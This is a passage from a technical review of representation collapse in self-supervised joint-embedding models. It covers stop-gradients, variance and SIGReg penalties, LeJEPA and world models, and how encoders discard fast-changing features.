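The drive γ is how strongly the target pulls the encoder up, the decay σ is how strongly the prediction's own size pulls it down, and β is how fast the copy follows the encoder. The direction grows if the ratio μ = γ/σ is above 1 and shrinks to zero if it is below 1.

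In the one-number model, the drive is aρ and the decay is a², so their ratio is μ = ρ/a. With ρ = 0.8, a predictor of a = 0.5 gives μ = 1.6, and the encoder grows. Predictors of 1 and 1.2 give μ = 0.8 and 0.67, and the encoder shrinks.

The threshold only describes whether the weights initially move away from zero. If both weights start at 1 and the predictor can learn, w shrinks at first, but a reaches 0.8 soon enough to prevent collapse, and w settles at 0.8 too. When w is close to zero, the predictor can't prevent collapse this way because its gradient contains w² and is too small to move a. De Melo Costa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks, which justifies treating the predictor as fixed early in training.

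Doubling the predictor's weights doubles the drive but quadruples the decay, so it halves μ. Large starting weights in the predictor therefore risk collapse. De Melo Costa and colleagues tested this on more than 800 configurations, using linear encoders and three tabular datasets. When little of the input was hidden, going from small to large predictors lowered average accuracy, normalized within each dataset, from 0.87 to 0.59 and the effective rank of the encodings from 16.3 to 5.9.

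The theory also predicts how many directions can survive, by counting those with μ above 1. The correlation between this prediction and the effective rank after training was 0.91 on two of the datasets and 0.62 on the third. The calculation requires telling the directions apart, which is hard in the third dataset because several of the strongest are about equally strong.

Masking affects both the drive and the decay, and its effect is less simple. De Melo Costa and colleagues argue that hiding more of the input weakens the link between the two views and so lowers μ. The final results fit this. With a small predictor, the heavily masked runs ended with an effective rank of 4.6, compared with 16.3 for the lightly masked runs. But the heavily masked runs started with a higher median μ, 2.5 compared with 1.8, so the starting median doesn't explain the effect of masking in these runs. Their formulas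 allow for this, because masking can raise μ in strong directions while lowering it in weak ones.

According to the theory, a moving average changes the speed of the initial movement but not its direction. In the one-number model with a = 0.5, w grows at a rate of 0.15 when the target uses the current weights, and at about 0.04 when it uses a delayed copy with β = 0.1. With a = 1.2, w shrinks instead, and the delayed copy slows the rate from 0.48 to about 0.03.

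A moving average can save some runs, even though it can't keep an encoder that is already near zero from collapsing. In Ponce and colleagues' simulations, it cut the share of collapsed runs from 18.0% to 7.2%. Those runs started with fairly large weights, so the predictor had time to change before the encoder got close to zero, and the moving average's delay gave it more time by slowing the shrinkage.

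De Melo Costa and colleagues used their analysis to design a predictor that initially returns its input almost unchanged. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of an image JEPA from 25.2% to 31.7% in runs of 30 passes through the data, but the advantage shrank in runs three times as long. When they froze this predictor at its starting weights, the encoder collapsed, as the one-number model does when a is fixed at 1, and the whole gain disappeared.

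The evidence that μ explains the gain on images is incomplete. The proofs cover linear networks and assume that the data and the predictor split into separate directions. On images, the estimate of μ at the start of training didn't distinguish the new predictor from the standard one. A difference appeared only after the researchers trained the predictor alone for a few steps. A high effective rank also wasn't enough for good accuracy on images, so counting the surviving directions doesn't show whether they carry useful information.

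## Preventing collapse without a stop-gradient

A designer can also let gradients flow through both branches and add a loss term that penalizes collapse. This term raises the loss of a collapsed encoder. With a stop-gradient, a collapsed encoder still has the lowest possible loss, so the method relies on training to end at a different solution.

In the one-number model, the full gradient pulls the encoder weight w toward zero with a strength of b = a² − 2aρ + 1. Suppose the designer adds the penalty (c/4)(w² − 1)², which is zero when the encoder's output has a variance of one. The gradient for w becomes

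∂L/∂w = w(b − c + cw²)

If c is larger than b, w settles at √(1 − b/c). With ρ = 0.8 and the best predictor, b is 0.36, so a penalty with c = 1 holds w at 0.8. The loss there is about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for a collapsed encoder. At c = 0.3, the penalty is too weak to prevent collapse.

The predictor matters much less with a penalty than with a stop-gradient. Removing the predictor (a = 1) guarantees collapse with a stop-gradient, but with the penalty at c = 1, removing it only raises b from 0.36 to 0.40, and w settles at 0.77 instead of 0.80.

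### Pushing different inputs apart

Contrastive methods compare each item with the other items in its batch. Let zᵢ and zᵢ′ be the encodings of two views of item i, s a measure of similarity such as the cosine, and τ a small constant. A common contrastive loss, InfoNCE, is

−s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ + log Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′)/τ)

where j runs over all N items. The first term pulls the two views of an item together, and the second pushes zᵢ away from everything else. If all the encodings are identical, the loss is log N, or about 5.5 for a batch of 256. If matching views have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, with τ = 0.1, the loss is about 0.01.

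The comparisons in a contrastive loss take a lot of computation. Huang (2026) points out in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* that good results often require many non-matching items. SimCLR gets them from very large batches, and MoCo gets them from a stored queue of earlier encodings. Comparing every pair in a batch of 4,096 means computing about 17 million similarities. The loss also pushes apart items that belong together, such as photographs of two dogs of the same breed.

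### Variance and covariance penalties

VICReg and Barlow Twins replace these comparisons with statistics of the whole batch. VICReg adds two penalties to the squared distance between views. The variance penalty is max(0, 1 − standard deviation) for each output coordinate, so it applies only when the standard deviation is below 1. The covariance penalty is the sum of the squared covariances between different coordinates. Without it, an encoder could partially collapse and still satisfy the variance penalty by copying one varying number into every coordinate.

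Barlow Twins computes the correlation between each coordinate of one view and each coordinate of the other. Its loss is the squared distance between this table and the identity matrix. Minimizing it pushes the correlation between matching coordinates toward one, so that the two views agree, and all other correlations toward zero, so that the coordinates carry different information.

VICReg penalizes a low standard deviation instead of a low variance, so the penalty's gradient keeps nearly its full strength when w is small, whereas the gradient of the variance penalty (c/4)(w² − 1)² fades toward zero. In the one-number model, even a weight of 0.1 on VICReg's penalty keeps w at about 0.28.

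VICReg and Barlow Twins need wide outputs. *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Liu, Suganuma and Okatani, 2022) reports that both methods reach 68.6% accuracy on ImageNet with 8,192 output coordinates. With 2,048, VICReg falls to 65.1% and Barlow Twins to 63.4%. The covariance matrix grows with the square of the width, so at 8,192 coordinates it has about 67 million entries.

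### Swapping the stop-gradient for a penalty

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a penalty of this kind can replace the stop-gradient. They began with a linear model of BYOL. Let F hold the encodings of a batch, scaled so that FFᵀ is their covariance (without subtracting the mean), and let W be the predictor. With a stop-gradient and weight decay, training shrinks the difference between WᵀW and FFᵀ to zero, just as it does w² − a² in the one-number model. When they trained BYOL on photographs with a linear predictor, W approached a diagonal matrix. If WᵀW is diagonal and matches the covariance, different output coordinates are uncorrelated, which is what VICReg and Barlow Twins enforce directly.

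They then removed the stop-gradient and added the penalty ‖WᵀW − W(FFᵀ)Wᵀ‖², which is a⁴(w² − 1)² in the one-number model. If the predictor is trained, it can bring the penalty to zero by shrinking to a = 0, and then nothing keeps w from shrinking too. Liu and colleagues therefore standardized each output coordinate to a mean of zero and a variance of one within the batch. Fixing the predictor at the identity also prevents this problem, because the penalty then reduces to (w² − 1)².

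The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen encoder after 100 passes through ImageNet.

| Standardized outputs | Predictor | Penalty | Stop-gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | trained | Yes | No | collapse |
| No | fixed | No | No | collapse |
| No | fixed | Yes | No | 62.6% |
| Yes | trained | No | No | 50.9% |
| Yes | trained | Yes | No | 61.4% |
| Yes | fixed | Yes | No | 58.7% |
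| Yes | fixed | No | Yes | 55.0% |

Liu and colleagues compare 55.0% with 61.4% and conclude that the penalty works better than the stop-gradient. But the predictor was fixed in the stop-gradient run, so 58.7% is the closer comparison. A stop-gradient also does little without a trained predictor, so this run is a weak test of the method.

SimSiam, which has both, is a stronger baseline. It reached 68.1% with the same number of training passes and the same projector, a small network that follows the encoder during training. Liu and colleagues' best version with that projector reached 67.3%. They raised it from 61.4% by giving the prediction error 25 times the weight of the penalty and computing the penalty separately on eight parts of each batch. With a projector of width 8,192, accuracy rose to 69.0%, slightly above VICReg and Barlow Twins. With BYOL's smaller projector, it was 63.7%, compared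 with 66.7% for BYOL. A penalty can therefore replace the stop-gradient with little or no loss of accuracy, but only with suitable weights and a wide enough projector.

### Reconstructing the input, or freezing the target

A designer can also train a decoder D to rebuild the input from its encoding by adding ‖D(f(x)) − x‖² to the loss. The input is fixed data, so training can't move it toward the reconstruction. If the encoder gives every photograph the same encoding, the decoder's best output is the average photograph, and the error stays as large as the variance of the data.

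The decoder adds computation, but the larger drawback is that the encoder has to keep details a designer may want it to drop, such as the texture of grass. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) explains that reconstruction requires encodings that are as informative as possible about the input.

Frozen targets avoid collapse without an added loss term. DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the results of actions, takes its targets from DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder that it keeps fixed. Its loss is only the squared error between the predicted and actual encodings of the next video frame. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) notes that this limits the model to what the pretrained encoder captures. Collapse also still has to be prevented when the encoder itself is trained. DINOv2's developers used a moving-average teacher for this.

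### SIGReg

Variance and covariance don't fully describe how encodings are spread out. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, the first drawn from a standard normal distribution and the second equal to the first or its negative, with equal probability. The points form an X. Each coordinate has a variance of one and their covariance is zero, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are both zero, even though the first number determines the absolute value of the second.

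Balestriero and LeCun's penalty, Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization (SIGReg), pushes the whole distribution of encodings toward a standard normal distribution, which has the same spread in every direction. At each training step, the software does the following:

1. It draws M random directions, each a vector a of length one. Balestriero and LeCun suggest 1,024.
2. It projects every encoding z in the batch onto each direction, which turns the batch into M lists of N ordinary numbers, a·z.
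3. It measures how far each list is from a standard normal distribution.
4. It averages the M results, multiplies by a weight λ and adds this to the prediction loss, which has the weight 1 − λ.

The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies the use of projections. If a distribution's projections onto every direction match those of a normal distribution, the whole distribution matches too. No finite set of directions guarantees a match, but drawing new directions at every step covers more of the space over time. Balestriero and LeCun found that 16 directions redrawn at each step can outperform thousands of fixed ones. In the X example, projecting onto a diagonal shows that the distribution isn't normal, because half the points land exactly on zero.

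For the third step, Balestriero and LeCun chose the Epps–Pulley test, which compares characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a list of numbers is the average of e^(itx) over the list, computed for many values of t, and it determines the distribution completely. For a standard normal distribution it is e^(−t²/2). The test statistic is

N ∫ |average of e^(itx) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

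where w(t) is a weighting function that favours small t. The code approximates the integral using 17 values of t between −5 and 5. At t = 2, the normal distribution has the value 0.14, while the X projected onto its diagonal has 0.51. For an encoder that outputs only zeros, the value is 1 at every t. With the weighting in Balestriero and LeCun's code, a batch of 128 such zeros scores about 52, while 128 draws from a normal distribution score about 1 on average.

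Other tests would also detect the difference, but they are harder to train with. Tests based on skewness and higher powers of the data can produce very large gradients when an encoding is far from the centre. Tests that sort the data are hard to differentiate and to split across processors. The gradient of the Epps–Pulley statistic has a fixed upper limit for any data, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the batch size. On an older Nvidia graphics card, the penalty took 0.5 milliseconds for 512 encodings and 26 milliseconds for 32,768.

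Balestriero and LeCun also argue that a normal distribution is the best target if nobody knows what the encoder will be used for. They prove that an equal spread in all directions minimizes the variance of a linear classifier's fitted weights. The normal distribution also minimizes a measure of the error for two kinds of nonlinear prediction, given a fixed total spread. If the task is known, an encoder may do better by giving more of the spread to the features that matter for it.

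### Removing the predictor and the teacher

LeJEPA combines SIGReg with a prediction loss. It takes two large crops and six small ones from each photograph, and this loss is the squared distance between each crop's encoding and the average encoding of the two large crops. The network has no predictor, stop-gradient or moving-average teacher, and gradients flow through all eight encodings.

Balestriero and LeCun tested putting the predictor and the teacher back. Their teacher is a copy of the encoder with averaged weights, and it computes the average encoding of the large crops. They trained three encoders, two vision transformers (ViTs) and a convolutional network (ResNet-50), for 400 passes through a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table lists the best accuracy over three projector sizes.

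| Predictor | Teacher | ResNet-50 | ViT-small | ViT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 83.9% | 81.1% | 80.4% |
| No | Yes | 83.5% | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| Yes | No | 83.6% | 81.9% | 80.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 82.8% | 82.6% | 79.8% |

No run collapsed, and the predictor made little difference on its own. The teacher raised accuracy by 3.0 points for ViT-small and 2.0 for ViT-tiny but didn't help ResNet-50. Averaging weights also improves networks trained with labels, where collapse isn't a danger, so these gains may not come from a more stable target.

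### A world model with two loss terms

Maes and colleagues applied the same idea to robot control with LeWorldModel. The model encodes each video frame and predicts the next frame's encoding from the current encoding and the action taken. Its loss is the prediction error plus 0.1 times SIGReg, and gradients flow through both the prediction and the target. The encoder has about 5 million parameters and the predictor about 10 million. Training uses recorded video and actions without rewards, and takes a few hours on one graphics card.

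To plan, the software encodes a picture of the goal and samples 300 random action sequences. The predictor estimates where each sequence would lead. The software keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal's encoding and samples new sequences around them, repeating this up to 30 times. It then carries out the resulting plan and plans again from the new frame.

Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with DINO-WM and with PLDM, an earlier world model that also trains its encoder without a stop-gradient. PLDM's loss has six adjustable weights and seven terms, including VICReg-style penalties across the batch and across time.

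| Task | Result for LeWorldModel |
|---|---|
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block into place) | ahead of both, with an 18% higher success rate than PLDM |
| Reacher (move a two-joint arm to a position) | ahead of both |
| OGBench-Cube (move a cube with a robot arm in 3D) | slightly behind DINO-WM |
| Two-Room (go through a door to a target) | behind both |

The Push-T result is the most convincing. Maes and colleagues tried 256 settings of PLDM's weights on that task, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its lower score. LeWorldModel also beat a version of DINO-WM that received extra measurements of the agent's own position and movement.

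Two-Room is the simplest of the four tasks, and Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg caused the poor result there. The scenes differ in only a few ways, which makes it hard to spread their encodings over a normal distribution with many dimensions. But a linear model could predict the agent's position from LeWorldModel's encodings as accurately as from PLDM's, so the encoder hadn't lost that information. The predictor or the planning may be at fault.

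LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, because DINO-WM represents each frame with about 200 times as many vectors. PLDM is about as fast as LeWorldModel. PLDM lets gradients reach the target, and DINO-WM's target is frozen. The planning results therefore compare SIGReg with other alternatives to a stop-gradient, and do not show how the same network would perform with a stop-gradient.

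### Modelling both encodings together

VICReg and SIGReg add a penalty to a separate prediction loss. Huang proposes to derive both parts from one probability model. Gaussian Joint Embeddings treats the encoding of the context, z_c, and that of the target, z_t, as a single draw from a normal distribution. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of their joint probability density, which splits into two terms:

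−log p(z_c, z_t) = −log p(z_t | z_c) − log p(z_c)

The first term is small when the context predicts the target well. The second contains the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the encodings occupy. Huang argues that this term lets the loss itself control variance and covariance, which reduces the need for stop-gradients and moving-average targets.

Joint likelihood prevents collapse only if something else sets the scale of the encodings. If the software computes the covariance from the same batch that it scores, the part of the loss that should pull matching pairs together becomes constant. Huang calls this the "Mahalanobis Trace Trap". In the one-number model, where the two views have encodings wx and wy, the loss is then 2·log w + ½·log(1 − ρ²) plus a constant, and it falls without limit as w shrinks. Fixing the covariance in advance also allows collapse,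 because the density is then highest when every encoding equals the mean.

Huang offers several remedies for the trap, including learned cluster centres and a weighted memory of earlier encodings. A mixture of normal distributions has a clearer advantage when one context fits several different targets, because it can represent each target separately. A squared error favours the average of the targets, which may resemble none of them.

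### Collapse on time series

Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, give the clearest evidence that SIGReg can fail in practice. They trained the same small transformer with seven methods on about 680,000 time series. When each method used its native augmentations (the random changes that produce the different views), the contrastive method SoftCLT and the teacher-based method DINO trained stably, but LeJEPA, which uses SIGReg, often collapsed.

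Major and colleagues then designed new views for LeJEPA. They split each series into a slow trend and fine detail. They made one view by suppressing small details and the other by adding noise to them. Both views keep the trend, so they have more in common.

The one-number model gives a possible reason why this could help. Without a predictor, the pull toward zero is b = 2(1 − ρ). A penalty of strength c = 1 prevents collapse at ρ = 0.8, where the pull is 0.4, but not at ρ = 0.4, where it is 1.2. SIGReg's push also fades as encodings shrink toward zero, so a weight that works for crops of photographs may be too small for views that share little. This explanation of LeJEPA's failures is a conjecture, but one could test it by raising λ while keeping the original views.

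With the new views, LeJEPA had the highest average accuracy on five of nine classification datasets when a linear classifier was trained on the frozen encoder's outputs. Its forecasts were worse than those from an untrained encoder on all seven forecasting datasets, with up to twice the error. Most of the other methods also failed to beat the untrained encoder at forecasting, so SIGReg alone doesn't explain the poor results.

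### Guarantees, tuning and accuracy

SIGReg has a stronger guarantee against collapse than a stop-gradient. If its penalty reaches zero in every direction, the encodings follow a normal distribution and can't have collapsed. For a stop-gradient, the proofs of non-collapse cover only simplified models and suitable starting weights. In practice, though, SIGReg's guarantee may not apply, because training balances the penalty against the prediction error and the penalty may stay well above zero, as it did in the time-series runs.

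The loss also becomes a better guide to the encoder's quality than it is with a stop-gradient. Balestriero and LeCun found a rank correlation of about 0.85 between low LeJEPA loss and high accuracy. Dividing the loss by λ^0.4 raised the correlation to nearly 0.99, though they chose the exponent by looking at the accuracies. A developer without labelled data could use such a loss to choose between models if the relationship holds for the new data.

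LeJEPA is easier to tune than PLDM or VICReg because it has one main weight, λ, and its accuracy on photographs is not very sensitive to that weight. With eight views and a ResNet-50, accuracy on the 100-class subset was 76.7% at λ = 0.001, 84.3% at 0.05 and 77.7% at 0.5. Stop-gradient methods have no penalty weight, but their results depend on the predictor's design and learning speed, on weight decay and sometimes on the averaging rate. The choice of views matters for both approaches.

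Neither approach is consistently more accurate. Balestriero and LeCun compared LeJEPA with I-JEPA, which uses a stop-gradient and a moving-average target, on eight image datasets. LeJEPA's encoder had 304 million parameters and trained for 100 passes through ImageNet, while I-JEPA's had 632 million and trained for 300. With all the labels available, LeJEPA averaged 79.5% and I-JEPA 78.5%, but an improved version of I-JEPA reached 80.7%. With one labelled example per class, LeJEPA averaged 29.6%, I-JEPA 30.2% and the improved version 32.1%. LeJEPA came close with a smaller network and fewer passes, although it encodes eight crops of every photograph in each pass.

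## How encoders discard what is hard to predict

In partial collapse, an encoder's representations differ between inputs but lack some of the information in them, which can include most of what its users need. Suppose a video game shows a bouncing ball and a scoreboard, and the encoding depends on the score but not on the ball. The encodings still vary from game to game, and the next encoding is easy to predict because the score rarely changes. JEPAs, which learn by predicting encodings, tend to keep features that change slowly or not at all, and a stop-gradient doesn't remove this bias.

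### Why slow features win

The one-number model shows the bias when it is extended to two features, each with its own encoder weight. In this example, the correlation between successive frames is ρ = 0.99 for a slow feature and ρ = 0.5 for a fast one. With the full gradient and the best predictor, the pull toward zero is 1 − ρ², which is 0.02 for the slow feature and 0.75 for the fast one. A variance penalty of strength c = 0.5 keeps the slow feature's weight at 0.98, but the fast feature's weight falls to zero. At c = 1, the fast feature keeps a weight of 0.5.

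A stop-gradient removes this pull, but slow features still have an advantage. With weight decay of strength λ, a feature can keep a nonzero weight only if ρ² is at least 4λ. At λ = 0.1, the slow feature's weight can settle at 0.88, but the fast feature's weight decays to zero from any starting value.

An encoder with more coordinates can still discard the fast feature by filling them with functions of the slow one. Suppose the slow feature s follows a standard normal distribution, and successive values are jointly normal. Then s, (s² − 1)/√2 and (s³ − 3s)/√6 each have a variance of one and are uncorrelated. They are the first of an infinite series, the Hermite polynomials, and the k-th has a correlation of ρᵏ between successive frames. At ρ = 0.99, the first 68 are all more predictable than the fast feature. An encoder with 68 coordinates can therefore satisfy VICReg's variance and covariance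 penalties while ignoring the fast feature, and its prediction error is lower than that of an encoder that includes it.

An encoder may discard fast-changing features even when they aren't random. A ball's path may follow exact rules, but the predictor has to learn them. It can predict a static background by copying, so the encoder may drop the ball before the predictor has learned how it moves.

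### Three games with known contents

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) built three simple games to find out which features an encoder keeps. In Pong, the player controls both bats, and the screen also shows a ball and a scoreboard. In Dino, a dinosaur jumps over a cactus under drifting clouds, and a row of hearts shows its remaining lives. In Golf, the player steers a ball past moving bars and a rotating cross on a wood-textured background. Six to eight numbers describe the positions and other visible features in each game, and the encoding has 192 coordinates, which is enough to hold them all.

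Karmann and colleagues trained each model on 10 million episodes of four frames and then froze the encoder. They trained a second network, called a probe, to predict each feature from the encoding. The probe's error is its mean squared error divided by the feature's variance, so 0 means the probe recovers the feature exactly and 1 means it does no better than guessing the average. They count a feature as preserved if the error is at most 0.1.

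The experiment compares the original LeWorldModel, which uses SIGReg and no stop-gradient, with a version that adds a stop-gradient on the target. Because both versions use the SIGReg penalty, the comparison measures the effect of adding a stop-gradient to a penalty, not the effect of a stop-gradient alone. The table gives average errors over three runs at the default settings and includes an untrained encoder as a baseline.

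| Game | Feature | Untrained encoder | Without stop-gradient | With stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | ball | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Pong | bats | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pong | score | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Dino | cactus | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Dino | clouds | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Dino | dinosaur | 0.12 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Dino | hearts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Dino | sky | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
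| Golf | bars | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Golf | cross | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Golf | ball | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Golf | wood texture | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

Without the stop-gradient, the Pong encoder preserved the score perfectly but lost the ball and both bats. An untrained encoder retained far more about them, so training removed information the encoder started with. In Dino, the error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps, then rose to 1.0 by step 20,000 and stayed there, with no sign of the problem in the training loss.

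The stop-gradient preserved much of the ball and bats in Pong, although the result for the bats varied widely between runs. In Dino it made the clouds and the cactus harder to recover. In Golf it preserved some information about the cross but lost much of the wood texture. Even in Pong, where it helped most, the average error was higher than the untrained encoder's.

### What remains after tuning

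Some of these differences come from the default strength of SIGReg, which may suit one version better than the other. Karmann and colleagues therefore searched for the best strength for each version and game.

| Average error | Pong | Dino | Golf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, without stop-gradient | 0.658 | 0.394 | 0.763 |
| Default, with stop-gradient | 0.171 | 0.645 | 0.811 |
| Tuned, without stop-gradient | 0.061 | 0.282 | 0.760 |
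| Tuned, with stop-gradient | 0.048 | 0.332 | 0.745 |
| MotionJEPA, same settings for all games | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.061 |

After tuning, the stop-gradient made little difference. In Pong, the best SIGReg weight was 100 without it and 0.2 with it. This fits the one-number model, where a penalty has to overcome the full gradient. In Dino, however, the best weight was 2 without the stop-gradient and 20 with it, so this explanation doesn't cover every case.

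Both tuned versions still lost the cactus in Dino and the bars and cross in Golf, with errors of about 1. A stop-gradient can change which features the encoder keeps at a given setting, but it doesn't remove the bias toward slow ones. These experiments didn't include a moving-average target.

### Training the encoder to keep changes

Karmann and colleagues' model, MotionJEPA, adds a task that requires information about movement. The software subtracts each frame from the next, which cancels everything static and leaves an image of what changed. A second encoder turns this difference image into a vector d. A small network then has to predict d from the ordinary encodings of the two frames. If those encodings omit a moving ball, the network can't predict the part of d that depends on the ball's movement.

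The vector d is a self-generated target that gradients reach, so the second encoder could collapse too. MotionJEPA therefore applies SIGReg to d as well as to the frame encodings, with weights of 2 and 0.25. In principle, d could still omit movements that are hard to predict, for the same reason that frame encodings do. This didn't happen to any serious extent in the three games, where every feature had an error below 0.1.

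It also helped to apply SIGReg across the frames of an episode as well as across episodes, because a static feature can't produce spread over time. After tuning, this version had an average error of 0.008 in Pong, but about 0.30 in Dino and Golf.

To test planning, Karmann and colleagues added wood-textured backgrounds to the four robot-control tasks from the LeWorldModel paper. The background differed between attempts but stayed fixed during each one. They also tested an inverse-dynamics version, which must infer the agent's action from two encodings. The table shows average success rates over the four tasks.

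| Model | Goal 25 steps away | Goal 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| LeWorldModel with SIGReg across frames | 41.7% | 31.9% |
| Inverse dynamics | 77.2% | 59.3% |
| MotionJEPA | 81.8% | 70.3% |
| MotionJEPA with inverse dynamics | 86.4% | 71.6% |

LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T was 4.0% for the nearer goals. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 96.0% for the same model in a similar test with the original backgrounds. A fixed, irrelevant background was therefore enough to make the model fail almost every time. The measured gap between LeWorldModel and MotionJEPA may be somewhat exaggerated, because LeWorldModel kept its default SIGReg weight. The planning tests also didn't include the version with a stop-gradient.

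Inverse dynamics needs a record of the agent's actions and mainly preserves what those actions control. In Pong, it preserved the bats almost perfectly but lost the ball and the score. MotionJEPA's extra task needs no action labels, but its second encoder increases the compute needed for training.

### Velocity and the effects of actions

Some information is missing from the target before training begins. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frozen in a Frame* that a single sharp image of a moving pendulum shows its position but not its velocity. Two pendulums in the same position that swing in opposite directions produce identical images, so any encoder that sees one frame at a time must encode them identically, even with a stop-gradient or a larger network.

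Zhang and colleagues tested LeWorldModel's released encoders on the four robot tasks. Linear probes explained 94% to 98% of the variation in position but none of the variation in velocity. They also failed to recover velocity from three successive encodings. The lack of velocity information in a single image doesn't explain this failure, because subtracting two successive positions gives an estimate of velocity. The probes may have failed because the movement between frames was smaller than the error in the decoded positions.

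A predictor given several frames can use velocity even if each target lacks it. In three simulated environments, Zhang and colleagues started a model from the same position with opposite velocities. A predictor given one frame predicted the same future for both velocities, while one given three frames distinguished them, though only weakly for a pole balanced on a moving cart.

Their own model adds a motion code, which it calculates from the differences between successive position encodings, and trains the predictor to forecast both. On a task that required stopping at a goal, it finished 55% closer to the goal than the one-frame model with the pendulum and 64% closer with the cart. The one-frame model has no access to velocity, so these gains are stronger evidence for the value of motion information than for this way of providing it.

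Qiao and colleagues studied a different kind of information loss, in which the encodings are diverse but contain little information about what an action will do. Penalties such as VICReg and SIGReg don't depend on which action led to each encoding. A model can therefore satisfy them by encoding visual detail while predicting nearly the same future for two actions with different results. A stop-gradient doesn't push the model to distinguish the actions either.

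The AVL-JEPA paper tested whether action sequences with very different physical results also had very different predicted encodings. It simulated 12 action sequences from each of 100 states in Two-Room. The rank correlation between physical differences and differences in predicted encodings was 0.35 for LeWorldModel and 0.53 for AVL-JEPA.

AVL-JEPA learns to infer the agent's actions from the change in encoding. In a second stage, it also learns to make the same prediction from a noisy image as from a clean one. On clean images, it improved the success rate from 88.4% to 93.2% in Two-Room and from 73.2% to 78.2% on a cube-moving task, but not on the other two tasks. With strong image noise, success on Push-T rose from 15.3% to 81.5%. Training on noisy images probably explains part of that gain, but success also rose from 14.0% to 62.0% on images with altered colour saturation, which training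 had not included.

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* reports a related problem in reinforcement learning. Predicting the next encoding tends to make the encodings of different states more alike, which reduces the range of goals for which an agent can find a good policy. The paper's method adds a penalty to counter this similarity.

### Classifiers that predict their own activations

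A network that simplifies its own targets can also look like a success. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to predict both the usual labels and their own activations, the values their hidden layers compute. The loss was the classification error plus a weight times the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual activations.

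The experiments used handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews, with ten repeats of each run. Self-prediction made the networks simpler by two measures. The output layer's weights clustered more tightly around zero, and the real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many parameters effectively matter near the trained solution, was lower. Accuracy usually changed little. It improved slightly on film reviews, but the two smallest digit classifiers failed to learn their main task when self-prediction had a high weight in the loss.

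Premakumar and colleagues welcome this effect and suggest that more predictable networks might cooperate better with others. They write that the predicted and actual activations both depend on the weights, and training could vary both. This implies that gradients reached the targets, so the networks could lower the loss by making their activations easier to predict, but the code is available only on request. They also report no comparison with a stop-gradient on the target, so their results don't show how much of the simplification came through the target.

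The one-number model suggests the comparison would be informative. The prediction and the target now come from the same activation, so ρ = 1 and the loss is ½w²(a − 1)². With the full gradient, w shrinks until the predictor reaches a = 1. With a stop-gradient on the target, the gradient for w is w·a(a − 1), which is negative when a is between 0 and 1, so w grows instead. In a real classifier, the classification loss also acts on the activations, so the effect could be weaker or absent.

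At a = 1, the predictor copies its input. A commenter on a forum post about the work, *self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, asked why training doesn't reach this solution. For a linear predictor with matrix W, activations h and no constant term, the loss is ‖(W − I)h‖², which is zero for every input when W equals the identity matrix I. The commenter noted that separate parts of the output layer predict activations and classify, so copying shouldn't hurt classification.

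The researchers replied that W moves toward the identity but doesn't reach it, because gradient descent finds local optima and has to balance the two tasks. The local optima explanation is weak, because with fixed activations this loss has no poor local optima in W. More likely, W receives almost no gradient in directions where the activations are close to zero, so it can stay far from the identity there without adding much to the loss.

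Another commenter suggested that a network might always predict zero and shrink its activations to match. Self-prediction would then act as a penalty on large activations. The commenter proposed testing such a penalty directly, and the researchers agreed to compare the two. The narrower output weights are some evidence against simple shrinkage, because smaller activations would need larger output weights to produce the same classification scores. A third commenter noted that the paper doesn't report how accurate the self-predictions were.

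The labels keep these classifiers from discarding information needed for the main task, but an encoder trained only to predict its own outputs has no labels to prevent this. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) instead proposes predicting how a network's function changes after an intervention on its internal structure. If gradients also flowed through that target, the network could lower its error by becoming less sensitive to the interventions.

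### Measuring what an encoder has kept

A common way to calculate effective rank starts from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which give the variance in each principal direction. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction i, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. The calculation needs no labels, so a developer can run it throughout training.

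Effective rank measures how many directions an encoder's outputs vary in, but not what those directions represent. The encoder that outputs 68 Hermite polynomials of one slow feature has an effective rank of 68, although all its outputs depend on a single number. A low rank isn't always bad, because a game with six changing quantities may need only a few directions. A useful feature with low variance adds almost nothing to the rank, even if a probe can recover it perfectly.

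Probes can show which features are missing, but only features that someone has labeled. An average score can hide a missing feature, so each feature needs its own score. A probe trained alongside the encoder needs a stop-gradient on its input, as Karmann and colleagues used. Otherwise the labels also train the encoder, which changes the features the probe is meant to measure.

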